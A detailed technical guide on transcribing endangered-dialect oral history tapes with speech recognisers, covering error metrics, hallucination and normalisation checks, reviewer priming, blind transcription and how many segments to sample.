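A recogniser can also have a good average error rate when it has failed on the part of the tape that matters. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, Wong and colleagues tried several settings of Whisper on oral histories from New Zealand's Chinese community, in which speakers switch between Cantonese and English. The setting with the best word error rate, 12.10%, did worse on the non-English segments that the recogniser did not support.

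A single word error rate for a whole recording can favour a recogniser that misses one language entirely. Suppose an interview has 900 words of English and 100 of Cantonese. A recogniser that gets 2% of the English wrong and leaves out all the Cantonese makes 118 errors, a word error rate of 11.8%. Another gets 10% of the English and 40% of the Cantonese wrong, a rate of 13%. The second ranks lower, although only it transcribed any Cantonese. The overall rate can also favour a model that leaves out faint speech. An archive should therefore calculate a separate rate for each language on the tape.

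A recogniser can get almost every word wrong and still have learned something. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, trained a recogniser on part of an eight-hour collection of fieldwork recordings in Uneme, an endangered language of Nigeria. Its word error rate was 99.7%, but its character error rate was 46.1% and its feature error rate was only 26.7%.

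A feature error rate breaks each sound into properties, such as whether the voice is on, whether air passes through the nose and where the tongue is. Writing *b* for *p* gets one property wrong and the rest right, so it counts as a small fraction of an error. The cost of replacing one sound with another is

cost = properties that differ / properties that apply to either sound

and the rate is the total cost of all the edits divided by the number of sounds in the reference. In Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, the same method gave 78.8% for words, 30.5% for characters and 15.1% for features. Tone was harder. The recogniser got 37% of tones wrong in Yoruba and 40% in Uneme, and in both languages a wrong tone can change the word.

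A transcript with almost every word wrong is still no use to a reader. But the feature error rate is more useful for deciding whether to continue training, and here it suggests that a better training method could work. Chen and colleagues trained only the last part of their model and left the encoder unchanged. When Zolkepli did the same with a CTC model, its character error rate stayed at 77.6%, whereas training the whole model reduced it to 12.7%.

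The Uneme team also recorded another speaker repeating some of the sentences slowly, word by word. The recogniser did much worse on these, with 83.7% of characters wrong. The researchers attribute this to the change of style, although the change of speaker may have contributed. Either way, an archive can't assume a model trained on conversation will handle a tape of carefully pronounced word lists.

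### Comparing systems on one interview

Published error rates can narrow the choice, but an archive needs to test recognisers on its own tapes. The oral historian Douglas A. Boyd has made a free tool for this, the Transcript Accuracy Auditor, which Digital Humanities Now's *A New Tool to Measure Machine-Generated Transcript Accuracy* (2026) recommends to archivists. The user supplies a corrected transcript and a machine transcript of the same interview. According to Boyd's website, Digital Omnium, the tool runs entirely in the browser and uploads nothing, so an archive can use it for restricted recordings.

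The Auditor counts substituted, missing and added words and reports the word error rate next to a second score, word information preserved. The usual formula for that score multiplies two proportions:

word information preserved = (matching words / words in the reference) × (matching words / words in the machine transcript)

If the interview has 1,000 words and a recogniser gets 900 of them right but adds 300 that nobody said, the score is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. The second proportion, 900 correct words out of 1,200 transcribed, drops whenever a recogniser adds words that nobody said.

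According to Digital Omnium's *Quick index*, the tool can remove fillers such as "um" and treat common spelling variants as the same word before scoring. This makes comparisons of English transcripts fairer, but in a dialect the archive may want to keep those variants. The corrected transcript should not start as a draft from one of the recognisers being compared, since the corrector may leave that recogniser's choices in place. One interview tests only one speaker, so a close result between two recognisers could be reversed on another tape.

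### Leaving the dialect untranscribed

If nothing transcribes the dialect well enough, an archive can still make the tapes easier to use. For example, San and colleagues built an index of Jimmie Barker's English comments on his Muruwari tapes. Only a third of the running time was speech, and software had to separate the English from the Muruwari before the recogniser could start. Barker's grandson can read the index to decide which tapes other people may hear. He had managed ten hours a year by listening, so the remaining 96 hours would have taken almost a decade.

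The system needed very little data. Trained on ten examples of each language, the sorting step scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.93 when trained on almost 3,900 examples. Those examples were necessary because the standard language detector most often labelled Barker's Australian English as Welsh. Training the recogniser on 39 seconds of transcribed English cut its word error rate from 36.3% to 19.1%, and 65 minutes cut it to 10.1%.

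The researchers also timed four people on half-hour recordings. Marking the segments and transcribing the English took 2.95 hours by hand and 2.36 hours with the software, a saving of 20%, nearly all of it in the transcription. The quality of the draft hardly affected correction time, which was 63 minutes with a recogniser that had a 36% word error rate, 55.5 minutes at 19% and 59.5 minutes at 14%. The sample is small, and the annotators knew Barker's voice well. Still, an archive whose recogniser already gives usable drafts may gain little by spending weeks on a slightly lower error rate.

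The weak point is sorting the speech by language. If the software labels a Muruwari phrase as English, the recogniser will write English words for it, and if it labels an English comment as Muruwari, the transcript will omit the comment.

Sparse transcription, which Steven Bird proposed in 2020, records only part of the dialect speech. Mahmudi and colleagues describe the annotator as linking stretches of speech to selected meaningful units instead of writing out every word. An entry such as "lannert, 14:32" is enough, and a speaker can confirm the word without having to spell a whole sentence. This leaves fewer places where a machine could add words nobody said, but it doesn't replace a full transcript, which Mahmudi and colleagues still consider a primary goal.

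### A decision table

The options can be combined, for example by fine-tuning a model for the dialect and using a general one for the English. The error rates below come from different tests, so they show roughly what to expect but can't be used to rank the options.

| Situation | Option | Transcripts needed | Reported errors | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language is on a general model's list | General model | None | Whisper: 32% of characters in 17 little-recorded languages | Invented text, dialect rewritten as the standard |
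| The dialect is on Omnilingual ASR's list | Omnilingual ASR | None | 18% of characters where training data were scarce; 52% of words in spontaneous African speech | Wrong script, poor results on conversation |
| The dialect is on no list, but someone can transcribe a few sentences | Omnilingual ASR with examples | Up to 10 short clips | 14% of characters, on recordings similar to the examples | Misspellings, weaker results if no related language is in the training data |
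| Someone can transcribe one to six hours | Fine-tuning, starting with a CTC model | 10 minutes for a trial, then 1 to 6 hours | 19% of words for one SENĆOŦEN speaker; 57% in Čakavian interviews | Rare words, new speakers, other kinds of recording, lost English |
| The tapes include commentary in a major language, or access is restricted | Transcribe only the commentary | 10 examples per language and about a minute of transcript | 19% of English words on the Muruwari tapes | Dialect mistaken for English, missing comments |
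| People mainly need to find particular words | Sparse transcription | A list of words and someone to confirm them | Depends on the words and the search method | Missed occurrences |

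## Checking a transcript without knowing the dialect

An archivist who doesn't know the dialect can't judge whether a transcript makes sense, but can still check it in several ways. Anyone can settle some of the questions these checks raise by listening to the tape, such as whether there is a voice at 14:32. Other questions, such as whether *lannert* is a word, require a speaker of the dialect.

Nearly all research on such checks concerns invented text, and most of it uses English. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) provide the most realistic data in *HALAS*. They ran seven recognisers over 119 hours of company earnings calls, selected short segments on which the outputs differed most, and paid ten annotators to mark the invented text. Whisper large-v3 had invented text in 23.8% of the 3,611 segments, far more than normal because the researchers chose difficult audio. The annotators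 marked a passage only if it had "no phonetic correspondence" with the sound. Replacing *lannert* with *lantern* would probably not count, because the two words sound similar, so a detector that does well on these data may still miss normalisation.

### Speech without text, and text without speech

Software can compare the transcript's timestamps with the output of a speech detector, then flag any text where the detector finds no voice and any speech longer than a few seconds that has no text. The archivist then listens to each flagged passage. This is probably the best check for text invented over silence or wind, and an easy way to find long omissions. It misses invented text that replaces somebody's words, because the times match, and faint speech that neither the detector nor the recogniser picks up.

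Speaking rate can reveal some errors that the timestamps don't. Speakers in the Bengali recordings of Dipto and colleagues averaged 131 words a minute, with regional averages between 118 and 149. An archive can work out the usual range for its dialect from any tapes that people have transcribed, preferably in characters per second of detected speech, since some languages have much longer words than others. If the range is 8 to 18 characters per second, a four-second segment with 200 characters is impossible, and a twenty-second segment with 40 is probably missing words.

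Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested this check and several others on Whisper's output for the earnings calls. They measured how often a check gives a segment with invented text a more suspicious score than a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Characters per second scored 68.2%, the best of the six simple measures that need no reference transcript. But it can't catch invented text of ordinary length, or normalisation such as *lantern* for *lannert*, which has the same number of letters.

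### Repeated strings and stock phrases

Loops are easy to find by searching for the same piece of text six or more times in a row. A song with a refrain will cause a false alarm, but a listener can count the repetitions in the recording without understanding the words. Loops tend to be specific to one model. Zolkepli ran the smaller turbo version of Whisper on clips where large-v3 had looped, and turbo looped on only 17.2% of them. Transcribing the segment again with another recogniser will often remove the loop.

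Repetition scored just 50.3% in the study by Jasiński and colleagues, mostly because only 18 of the 3,611 outputs contained a loop.

Recognisers also repeat the same invented phrases. In HALAS, each model's ten most common phrases made up an average of 55% of its invented passages. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes the "Bag of Hallucinations", a list of such phrases collected by running Whisper on recordings without speech. The published version has 294 phrases, chosen from a tally of about 30,000.

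A list of this kind catches less invented text than one would expect. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala listed the phrases that Whisper often invents and deleted every match from its output. The share of clips without speech that still had text fell from 44.25% to 38.75% in one collection of sounds, and from 76.08% to 75.41% in another. A longer list is of limited help because most entries are fragments that occurred only once, about 90% of them in a merged list, according to Zolkepli.

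On real speech, a list of commonly invented phrases can also match phrases that somebody said. All seven recognisers in HALAS invented "okay", "thank you" and "question", which are common on earnings calls. In the study by Jasiński and colleagues, checking for listed phrases scored 53.8%, barely better than guessing. The score rose to 77.6% when they also used a reference transcript to confirm that the speaker had not said the phrase.

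Matches are more reliable where a speech detector has found no voice. In Zolkepli's test, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on such clips were exactly a phrase from the list, compared with roughly 20% on clips with speech. But if the detector has found no voice, the archivist already knows that the text is wrong. An archive will probably get more out of a short list of phrases that nobody could have said on a field tape, such as subtitle credits and requests to subscribe, in every language the recogniser can write.

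### The recogniser's own confidence

Many recognisers can attach a confidence score to each word, and software can highlight the words that score low. Omitted words have no score, so they can't be highlighted. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. Highlighting caught between 36% and 64% of the errors, depending on the recogniser, and only 41% to 55% of the highlighted words were wrong. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the best threshold for each transcript, which an archive couldn't find without a correct transcript.

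Thirty-six native speakers of German also corrected transcripts in German. They removed 47% of the errors without highlighting and 48% with it. They heard the audio only once, so highlighting might help more when people can replay it, but the participants all knew the language, which an archivist may not.

Noise makes confidence scores less reliable. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added noise to English sentences and ran Whisper's medium model on them. About 11% of the output was wrong but had a confidence above 70% when the noise was at least three times as powerful as the speech, compared with 5% when the speech was clearly louder than the noise. They reduced the 11% to 6.6% by training a small network to recognise overconfident words and lower their scores, but this requires transcribed speech to train on.

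Confidence scores are even less useful for detecting normalisation. In the *lannert* example, the decoder gave *lantern* fifty times the probability of *lannert*. If those were the only candidates, its confidence in the wrong word would be about 98%.

### The decoder's internal states

A model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, are more informative than its scores. Jasiński and colleagues recorded these activations in Whisper's decoder as it generated text. They trained a small network to predict from the whole sequence of activations at two layers whether a segment contained invented text, using the annotators' labels as the correct answers.

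They compared detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of inventions that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| What the detector uses | F1 with a reference transcript | F1 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of the text | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| A language model's judgement | 58.7% | 32.8% |
| Whisper's own scores | Not tested | 23.6% |
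| The decoder's internal states | Not needed | 62.1% |

Text measures work well when there is a reference transcript, because the strongest of them, such as the character error rate, compare the output with it. Checks based on the speech recognition model's internal states work almost as well without a reference, so they are the best option for an archive that has none. Most of the errors that every method missed were single short words, such as "was".

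The detector needs access to the model's internal states, which commercial transcription services don't give, and somebody has to label a few thousand outputs to train it. It has been tested on Whisper with English speech. A simpler version that Barański and colleagues trained on the same labels also worked on a different collection, with an F1 of 77.3%, so the signal isn't limited to earnings calls. But the internal states might look abnormal for a dialect Whisper has never encountered, even where the transcript is right.

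*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) applies a similar idea to recognisers built around a language model, using a record of which parts of the audio the model drew on. These models invented text in up to 20% of their outputs for noisy phone calls.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when invented text is rare. Suppose an archive has 10,000 segments, and 100 of them contain invented text. A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 80 segments correctly and 495 wrongly.

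| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No invented text | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 575 segments, of which about one in seven (80) contain invented text, and misses another 20 that do. The archive should mark the flagged segments for review rather than delete them, because deleting them all would also remove 495 good segments.

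The detector is still worth using. At a minute per segment, playing the 575 it flags takes less than ten hours, while playing all 10,000 would take 167. Invented text appears in 0.2% of the segments it doesn't flag, compared with 1% of all segments.

The detector in this example is better than the best one from Jasiński and colleagues that works without a reference transcript. Theirs caught 66.7% of the segments with invented text, and its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged 8% to 9% of the clean ones. In the same archive it would flag about 900 segments, and 67 of them would contain invented text. It might do better on easier audio, since the clean segments in HALAS were also hard to transcribe.

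### Checking the text against the sound

A phone recogniser transcribes individual speech sounds, or phones, in phonetic symbols. *Multilingual Dysarthric Speech Assessment Using Universal Phone Recognition and Language-Specific Phonemic Contrast Modeling* (2026) explains that it works without a language model, whose predictions can hide what a speaker pronounced. To check a transcript, software converts its spelling into the sounds it implies, compares these with the phone recogniser's output and flags the segments where the two differ greatly.

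The strongest universal phone recogniser is probably the one in *An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition* (Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its feature error rate, which gives partial credit for similar sounds, averaged 17.7% on multilingual test sets but was 36% to 44% in its three worst languages, Lendu, Wu Chinese and Kakua. Software generated its training labels from ordinary spelling, so the labels follow dictionary pronunciations, and the model may lean towards those pronunciations too. *Improving Zero-Shot Phonetic Classification through Language-Agnostic Articulatory Features* (2026) found that current phone recognisers are poor at telling apart sounds missing from their training.

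The phone recogniser is accurate enough to catch a whole invented sentence, because almost none of it would match the sound. It should also catch some translated words, such as *toll* for the Swiss German *lässig*. But *lannert* and *lantern* differ in only two sounds, about 12% of the roughly seventeen in the sentence. That is less than the recogniser's average error, so the check would miss the mistake unless the software compared the texts word by word, and then it would also flag many correct words.

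Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, work in the opposite direction. They take a speech synthesiser and calculate how probable the recording would be if the transcript were right:

score = Σ over slices t of −log p(soundₜ | text, earlier sound)

A high score means a poor fit, and peaks show where the text and the sound don't match. The researchers used the score to choose among five candidate transcripts from Whisper, which reduced the word error rate on English phone conversations from 15.0% to 11.9%. They tested the method on English and on speech that mixes English with Mandarin. For a dialect, the synthesiser would have to reproduce roughly how the dialect sounds, or correct transcripts might get high scores. The method can only choose *lannert* if one of the candidates contains it.

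### When two recognisers agree

Running a second recogniser and comparing the outputs is easy, and disagreement is a good guide to difficult audio. Barański and colleagues chose segments where recognisers disagreed, and on average 31% of the outputs contained invented text. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) uses a strong recogniser's output in place of a reference transcript to estimate another recogniser's error rate.

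Agreement between two recognisers is weak evidence that a dialect word is right, because their errors on dialect words are related. Two models trained on standard English both lack *lannert*, and both are likely to replace it with *lantern*. If their errors were unrelated, two recognisers that each get 10% of words wrong would both be wrong about the same word only 1% of the time, and they would seldom choose the same wrong word.

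Dipto and colleagues list twenty Bengali dialect words that both a standard recogniser and its dialect-trained version got wrong. For three of them, both wrote the same standard word, such as *tai* for the Sylhet word *tainer*. The two models are closely related, so unrelated ones may share errors less often. HALAS suggests that unrelated models still share many errors, because thirteen invented words and phrases appeared in the output of all seven recognisers, which came from different developers.

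Adding more recognisers doesn't solve this. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) uses a panel of recognisers to look for mistakes in human transcripts of parliamentary speeches. When the recognisers all agree on a different reading, the researchers treat the transcript as wrong. In a dialect archive, that rule could replace a correct *lannert* with *lantern*.

It helps to compare transcripts from recognisers with different designs. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026), which tests recognisers on atypical speech, found that CTC models tend to stay closer to what a person said and text-generating models to what the person meant. This held even among models that one company had trained on the same data. When Sayed and colleagues bypassed the last encoder block in a CTC model and a transducer, none of the 354 judged outputs was a fluent invention. If Whisper invents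 a sentence, a CTC model is therefore unlikely to produce the same one.

For many endangered dialects, both recognisers will be so inaccurate that they disagree about nearly every word. The archivist then learns from the comparison only that neither transcript is reliable.

### Asking a language model

A language model like those behind chatbots can flag what looks wrong in a transcript. It will probably catch a request to subscribe, or a paragraph in the wrong language. Jasiński and colleagues got their best results by giving Gemini 3 Flash a list of Whisper's typical inventions and ten worked examples, but without a reference transcript its F1 was only 32.8%. More recent models may do better, but they would still have only the text, not the recording, and Barański and colleagues note that the invented passages are often fluent and short.

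In a dialect transcript, fluency is a misleading sign of accuracy. "She hung the lantern by the door" is a far more probable English sentence than the one the woman said. A language model asked to find errors would be likely to miss this one, and to flag *lannert* in a faithful transcript. If the archivist accepted its corrections, the check itself would normalise the transcript.

Some language models accept audio, but this should help only if they can recognise the dialect's sounds. Bharadwaj and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, transcribe speech sounds. Its feature error rate on the multilingual sets was 53.8%, three times that of their phone recogniser.

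### Words from an old glossary

Many archives have a word list that an earlier linguist compiled, and it may be their best tool for detecting normalisation. The archivist picks common words whose dialect form differs from the standard one, such as pronouns and everyday verbs, and counts how often the dialect forms appear in the machine transcript. Unlike dialect-word recall, this method doesn't require a human transcript of the same tape.

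Suppose that 150 such words account for 8% of a linguist's transcript of a similar recording. They should then appear about 400 times in a machine transcript of 5,000 words. If they appear only 12 times, the recogniser is almost certainly writing the standard forms instead. The difference could well be this large, because the standard Bengali recogniser captured at most 9% of the dialect words in any region.

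The count can show that a tape's transcript has been normalised, but not where. A low count may also mean that the speaker switched to the standard language for the visiting linguist. An ordinary count doesn't guarantee that the rarer words survived, because a small glossary leaves most of them out. *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark* (2025), on a Francoprovençal variety of southern Italy, reports that 70% of the words in one set of transcripts were absent from another. The archivist should accept the glossary's old spellings and any known variants, and leave out words that are spelled like a standard word with a different meaning.

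### Planting recordings with known transcripts

An archive can also add recordings that already have transcripts to each batch and score the recogniser on those. They could be tapes that a linguist transcribed years ago, or stories that a speaker read from a text. If the existing transcripts are in dialect spelling, this measures every kind of failure, including normalisation. It also catches mundane mistakes, such as a wrong language setting.

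The planted recordings must not have been used to train the recogniser, so some published recordings are unsuitable. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* measures how often recognisers reproduce mistakes in a test set's reference transcripts even though the audio supports a different reading. A recogniser that does this has probably learned the style or content of the transcripts, and its score will overstate its accuracy.

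The planted recordings should also resemble the rest of the batch in age, noise and kind of speech. If 1% of segments contain invented text, the archive needs to plant about 300 segments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does.

A text the speaker was reading from can also help to verify individual segments. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) accepted a recogniser's output only when it exactly matched the words a Dutch child had been asked to read. At least 98.3% of the accepted transcripts were correct, but the method accepted only 42.0% of the utterances in quiet recordings and 18.1% in noisy ones. The children had misread about half the prompts, so the method could not have accepted many more than half of the utterances.

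Archives with recordings of Bible readings or prompted sentences could do the same, as long as the text is in the dialect. If a speaker translated a standard-language text into dialect as she read, a recogniser that normalised everything would match the text perfectly.

### Which check catches what

Normalisation is the hardest failure to catch. Only the glossary and the planted recordings give much evidence of it, and neither shows which words were affected in the transcript of an ordinary tape.

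| Check | Text invented in silence | Text invented over speech | Missing speech | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times of speech and text | Catches most | Misses | Catches long gaps | Misses |
| Speaking rate | Catches very long text | Catches very long text | Catches long gaps | Misses |
| Repeated strings | Catches loops | Catches loops | Misses | Misses |
| Stock phrases | Catches some | Many false alarms | Misses | Misses |
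| Confidence scores | Weak | Weak | Misses | Misses |
| Decoder's internal states | Promising | Best without a reference, in English | Not tested | Not tested, probably misses |
| Phone recogniser | Should catch most | Should catch whole sentences | Should catch long gaps | May catch translated words, misses small changes |
| Second recogniser | Catches some | Catches more if the designs differ | Catches some | Misses when both write the standard word |
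| Language model | Catches obvious cases | Catches obvious cases | Mostly misses | May prefer the normalised text |
| Glossary words | Misses | Misses | Misses | Shows that it happens, not where |
| Planted recordings | Estimates how often | Estimates how often | Estimates how often | Estimates how often, if the transcripts are in dialect spelling |

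## Checking a sample with people who know the dialect

Automatic checks can point an archivist to suspicious passages, but only someone who knows the dialect can confirm that the woman on the tape said *lannert*. If three fluent speakers each gave an archive one eight-hour day a month, they would work 288 hours a year. At 36 hours of work per hour of audio, the rate Diarra and colleagues measured for Bambara, they could correct eight hours of tape. The archive has to judge the rest of its transcripts from this small sample, so it needs to choose the sample well and avoid influencing what the speakers hear.

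### Errors that look right and sound right

The obvious approach is to give a speaker the recording and the machine transcript and ask for corrections. The most detailed evidence on the errors they would face comes from English. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, November 2026) used about five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester. All had non-standard accents, and nine had family from the Punjab. They wore microphones in a quiet room, so the sound was far better than on most field tapes. The recogniser was CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper whose developers adapted it to write down hesitations and invent less text.

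The speech recognition system made 1,341 errors, which affected about 10% of the text. Substitutions made up 59% of them. The researchers checked whether each substitution preserved the sentence's meaning, whether it made sense in context, and how closely it matched the sound of the original. The meaning changed in 88.5% of cases, though sometimes only slightly, as when "I didn't know that" became "I don't know that". About half the substitutions made sense in context, and 68.5% sounded at least partly like the original.

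Many of the errors are easy to spot, such as "good monkey" for Gurmukhi, the script used for Punjabi. But 26.5% of the substitutions made sense, sounded like the original and meant something else. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and "When's he coming?" became "When did you come in?". There were about 210 of these errors in 65 minutes of speech, or roughly three a minute.

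The recogniser was inconsistent even with names it could write. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16, but elsewhere wrote "Baffin", "Brazil" or "profile". A checker who sees a village name spelled correctly on one page can't assume it is right on the next. These errors matter because place names are among the words people are most likely to search for.

In another 69 passages, the researchers could not work out what the speaker had said. The recogniser wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the gap. None of the 69 count towards the 1,341 errors, because nobody knows what the correct words are. A checker who can't understand such a passage may leave the recogniser's text in place.

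The true number of errors is probably higher. The three researchers took turns correcting CrisperWhisper's draft to make their reference transcripts, which then went through several more rounds of review. They report that they missed several errors at first, despite their training in phonetics and speech perception.

People without that training are likely to miss more. In a pilot study that Harrington and Tompkinson presented in July 2026, reviewers corrected machine transcripts of clear recordings, but fewer than half corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)* to a House of Lords committee gives an example from what may be the same experiment. A speaker said "But yeah, no", the recogniser transcribed this as "Yeah I know", and only 40% of participants corrected it.

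### How a draft changes what people hear

One likely reason is priming, in which reading a transcript makes a listener hear the words in it. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, measured it with an emergency call from New Zealand in which a man reports finding his family murdered. Years later, a police officer digitising the tape thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for both the prosecution and the defence agreed that he was wrong.

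Fifty students listened to a 15-second extract as often as they liked. None heard the officer's phrase unprompted. The researchers then told them that some people thought they had heard it, and around half agreed that the man might have said it.

The researchers also suggested a more plausible phrase, "I can't breathe". In the group that received the officer's false phrase first, 36% had heard "I can't breathe" unprompted, but only 16% still did after the false suggestion. When the researchers then suggested "I can't breathe" to this group, 68% accepted it, compared with 84% of the group that received that suggestion first. The false phrase therefore made some listeners less likely to accept a better one.

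Of the fifty students, 19 heard no words at first, but after one suggestion only seven still heard none. A recogniser that transcribes wind or breathing as a sentence gives a checker the same kind of suggestion. The checker usually has less warning than the students, who knew they were taking part in a perception experiment.

Those four seconds were unusually indistinct, and priming should be weaker where speech is clear. The reviewers in the pilot had clear recordings, so they may have missed some errors through haste instead. Reading along with a fairly good transcript is dull, and reviewers stop paying close attention. Someone who listens without a transcript can't copy its mistakes, whatever caused the reviewers to miss them.

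Priming could be especially strong for normalised dialect. Most speakers of an endangered dialect also know the standard language, and some use it more than the dialect, so a speaker who reads *lantern* and hears something close to it has little reason to replay the tape.

### Transcribing the sample blind

Blind transcription means writing down what is on the recording before seeing any machine output. Similarly, Harrington explains that experts in forensic laboratories usually start with no information about the case and receive relevant details only after several drafts. In one case, the police believed that two people were discussing quantities of drugs, but an expert working independently found that they were talking about how much weight they could lift at the gym.

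An archive could use this procedure:

1. Draw short segments at random from the whole running time of the tapes, including stretches for which the recogniser wrote nothing. Keep any segments that automatic checks have flagged in a separate group, because they would make the error rate look too high.
2. Give a speaker the sound of each segment, with a few seconds on either side and no text. Withhold the notes on the tape cover until the first draft is finished.
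3. Ask the speaker to write what is there, following the archive's specification, and to mark anything unclear. Someone who doesn't write the dialect can repeat it slowly for another person to write down.
4. Save that version unchanged, then have software line it up with the machine's.
5. Ask a second person who knows the dialect to listen to each place where the versions differ, first without text and then with both versions in random order and unlabelled. That person can accept one, both or neither.
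6. Count invented passages, missing speech, normalised words and other errors separately.

The third step allows for dictation because people who speak a language very well may be uncomfortable writing it. *Omnilingual ASR* reports this problem from work commissioning new recordings, and also reports that each step away from the original speaker made accurate transcription harder. A speaker who can write the dialect should therefore do so.

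The fifth step is needed because a difference between the two versions is not always the machine's error. For *WERd* (2017), native speakers of Egyptian Arabic, which has no fixed spelling, transcribed the same broadcasts as literally as they could. Most of their transcripts still differed by about 15% after software standardized the most common spelling variants, and the two Ikema annotators disagreed on even more words.

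Blind transcription is slow. Three hundred ten-second segments make 50 minutes of audio. Transcribing them would take 12.5 hours at Bowern's estimated rate for Yan-nhangu of 15 minutes per minute of audio, or 33 hours at a rate of 40 hours per hour of audio. Correcting a draft at Bowern's speed would take only about four hours. Ten seconds is a sensible segment length, since Diarra and colleagues' transcribers found segments of more than 15 seconds much harder.

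A blind transcript takes extra hours to make, but the archive can use it to test every recogniser it tries in future, even after the speaker has died.

### When correcting a draft is good enough

For most of a collection, there is only time to correct drafts, and this can work well under good conditions. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) describes a study of online Spanish classes in which transcribers proficient in English and Spanish corrected Zoom's transcripts. Other annotators transcribed a small part of the audio without a draft, and their transcripts closely matched the corrected ones. The transcribers had clear instructions to keep the learners' mistakes, which, like dialect forms, are tempting to correct.

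Corrections made in a hurry are much less thorough. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups corrected captions while a video played. They reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2% on average, so about two-thirds of the errors remained.

An archive can run the classroom test on its own material. One speaker corrects the drafts of thirty segments, and another transcribes the same segments without seeing the drafts. If correction reduces the number of errors from 80 to four, it has removed 95% of them, which is more than enough for a search index and probably enough for a learners' reader. If 30 remain, the archive should stop relying on corrected drafts for that kind of tape. The archive should also check which errors remain, because four dialect words changed to standard ones would matter more to a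 dictionary maker than four missing hesitations.

Correcting the draft is most likely to be good enough when the sound is clear, the draft is mostly right and the checker is fluent. It is a poor way to estimate an error rate, because any errors the checker misses aren't counted. If a linguist wants to cite a tape as evidence for a rare word or an unusual construction, someone should transcribe that passage without seeing the draft, however good the rest of the transcript is.

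Speakers may prefer to transcribe without a machine draft, as members of some speaker communities did in a 2021 study cited in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*.

### How many segments to check

The numbers in this part are invented, but the calculations apply to any archive. Suppose that a collection has 10,000 segments, and that speakers check 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no invented passage. If a share *p* of all segments contained one, the chance of finding none in 300 would be

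(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The archive can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of its segments contain invented text, which could still mean about 100 invented passages in the collection. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of segments checked, so lowering it to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 segments.

If the speakers find a few invented passages, the limit rises. Three in 300 is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

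The calculation assumes that the checkers notice every invented passage. If they catch only half, the chance of finding none is (1 − p/2)³⁰⁰, and the upper limit doubles to about 2%. The pilot results suggest that people correcting a draft could realistically catch only half.

It also assumes that errors are spread evenly, which they usually aren't. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, gave separate results for each of the thirteen men from Bradford and Leicester. Nine had word error rates between 6% and 8.5%, but the full range was 3.06% to 32.39%. One man accounted for 399 of the 1,341 errors, or 30%. A check of three of the thirteen men, chosen at random, would have had a 77% chance of missing him.

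An archivist could not easily have picked him out beforehand either, because Wormald and Harrington found that no single feature predicted the error rate. He spoke fast, articulated loosely and often broke off or repeated words. But the man with the fewest errors spoke almost as fast, though he articulated very clearly, and the man who hesitated most had a fairly average number of errors. The recogniser got 93% of the instances of "um" and "uh" right but did badly with half-finished words.

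When errors cluster, ten segments from one tape tell the archive less than ten segments from ten tapes. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of segments, *m* is the number from each tape, and ρ is the correlation between segments from the same tape, which ranges from 0 (they are no more alike than segments from different tapes) to 1 (either all of them have the error or none do). With ten segments from each of 30 tapes and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample is 300 / 2.8, or about 107 segments. If none of the 300 contains an invented passage, the upper limit on the share of segments with one is about 2.8%.

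| Sample of 300 segments with no invented passage found | Checkers catch | Effective sample | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of 300 tapes | All | 300 | 1.0% |
| One from each of 300 tapes | Half | 300 | 2.0% |
| Five from each of 60 tapes | All | 167 | 1.8% |
| Ten from each of 30 tapes | All | 107 | 2.8% |
| Ten from each of 30 tapes | Half | 107 | 5.5% |

These limits are approximate, and an archive won't know the correlation until it has checked some tapes. Still, the table shows that spreading the sample across more tapes makes a large difference and requires no extra segments. A checker needs a little time to get used to each voice, so two or three segments per tape may be a reasonable compromise. If possible, the sample should include every speaker in the collection at least once.

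Normalisation is much more common than invention, so a smaller sample is enough to measure it. If a recogniser replaces a third of the dialect words, a random sample of 200 dialect words gives a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if the words come from only a few tapes. A few pages of blind transcript would contain that many.

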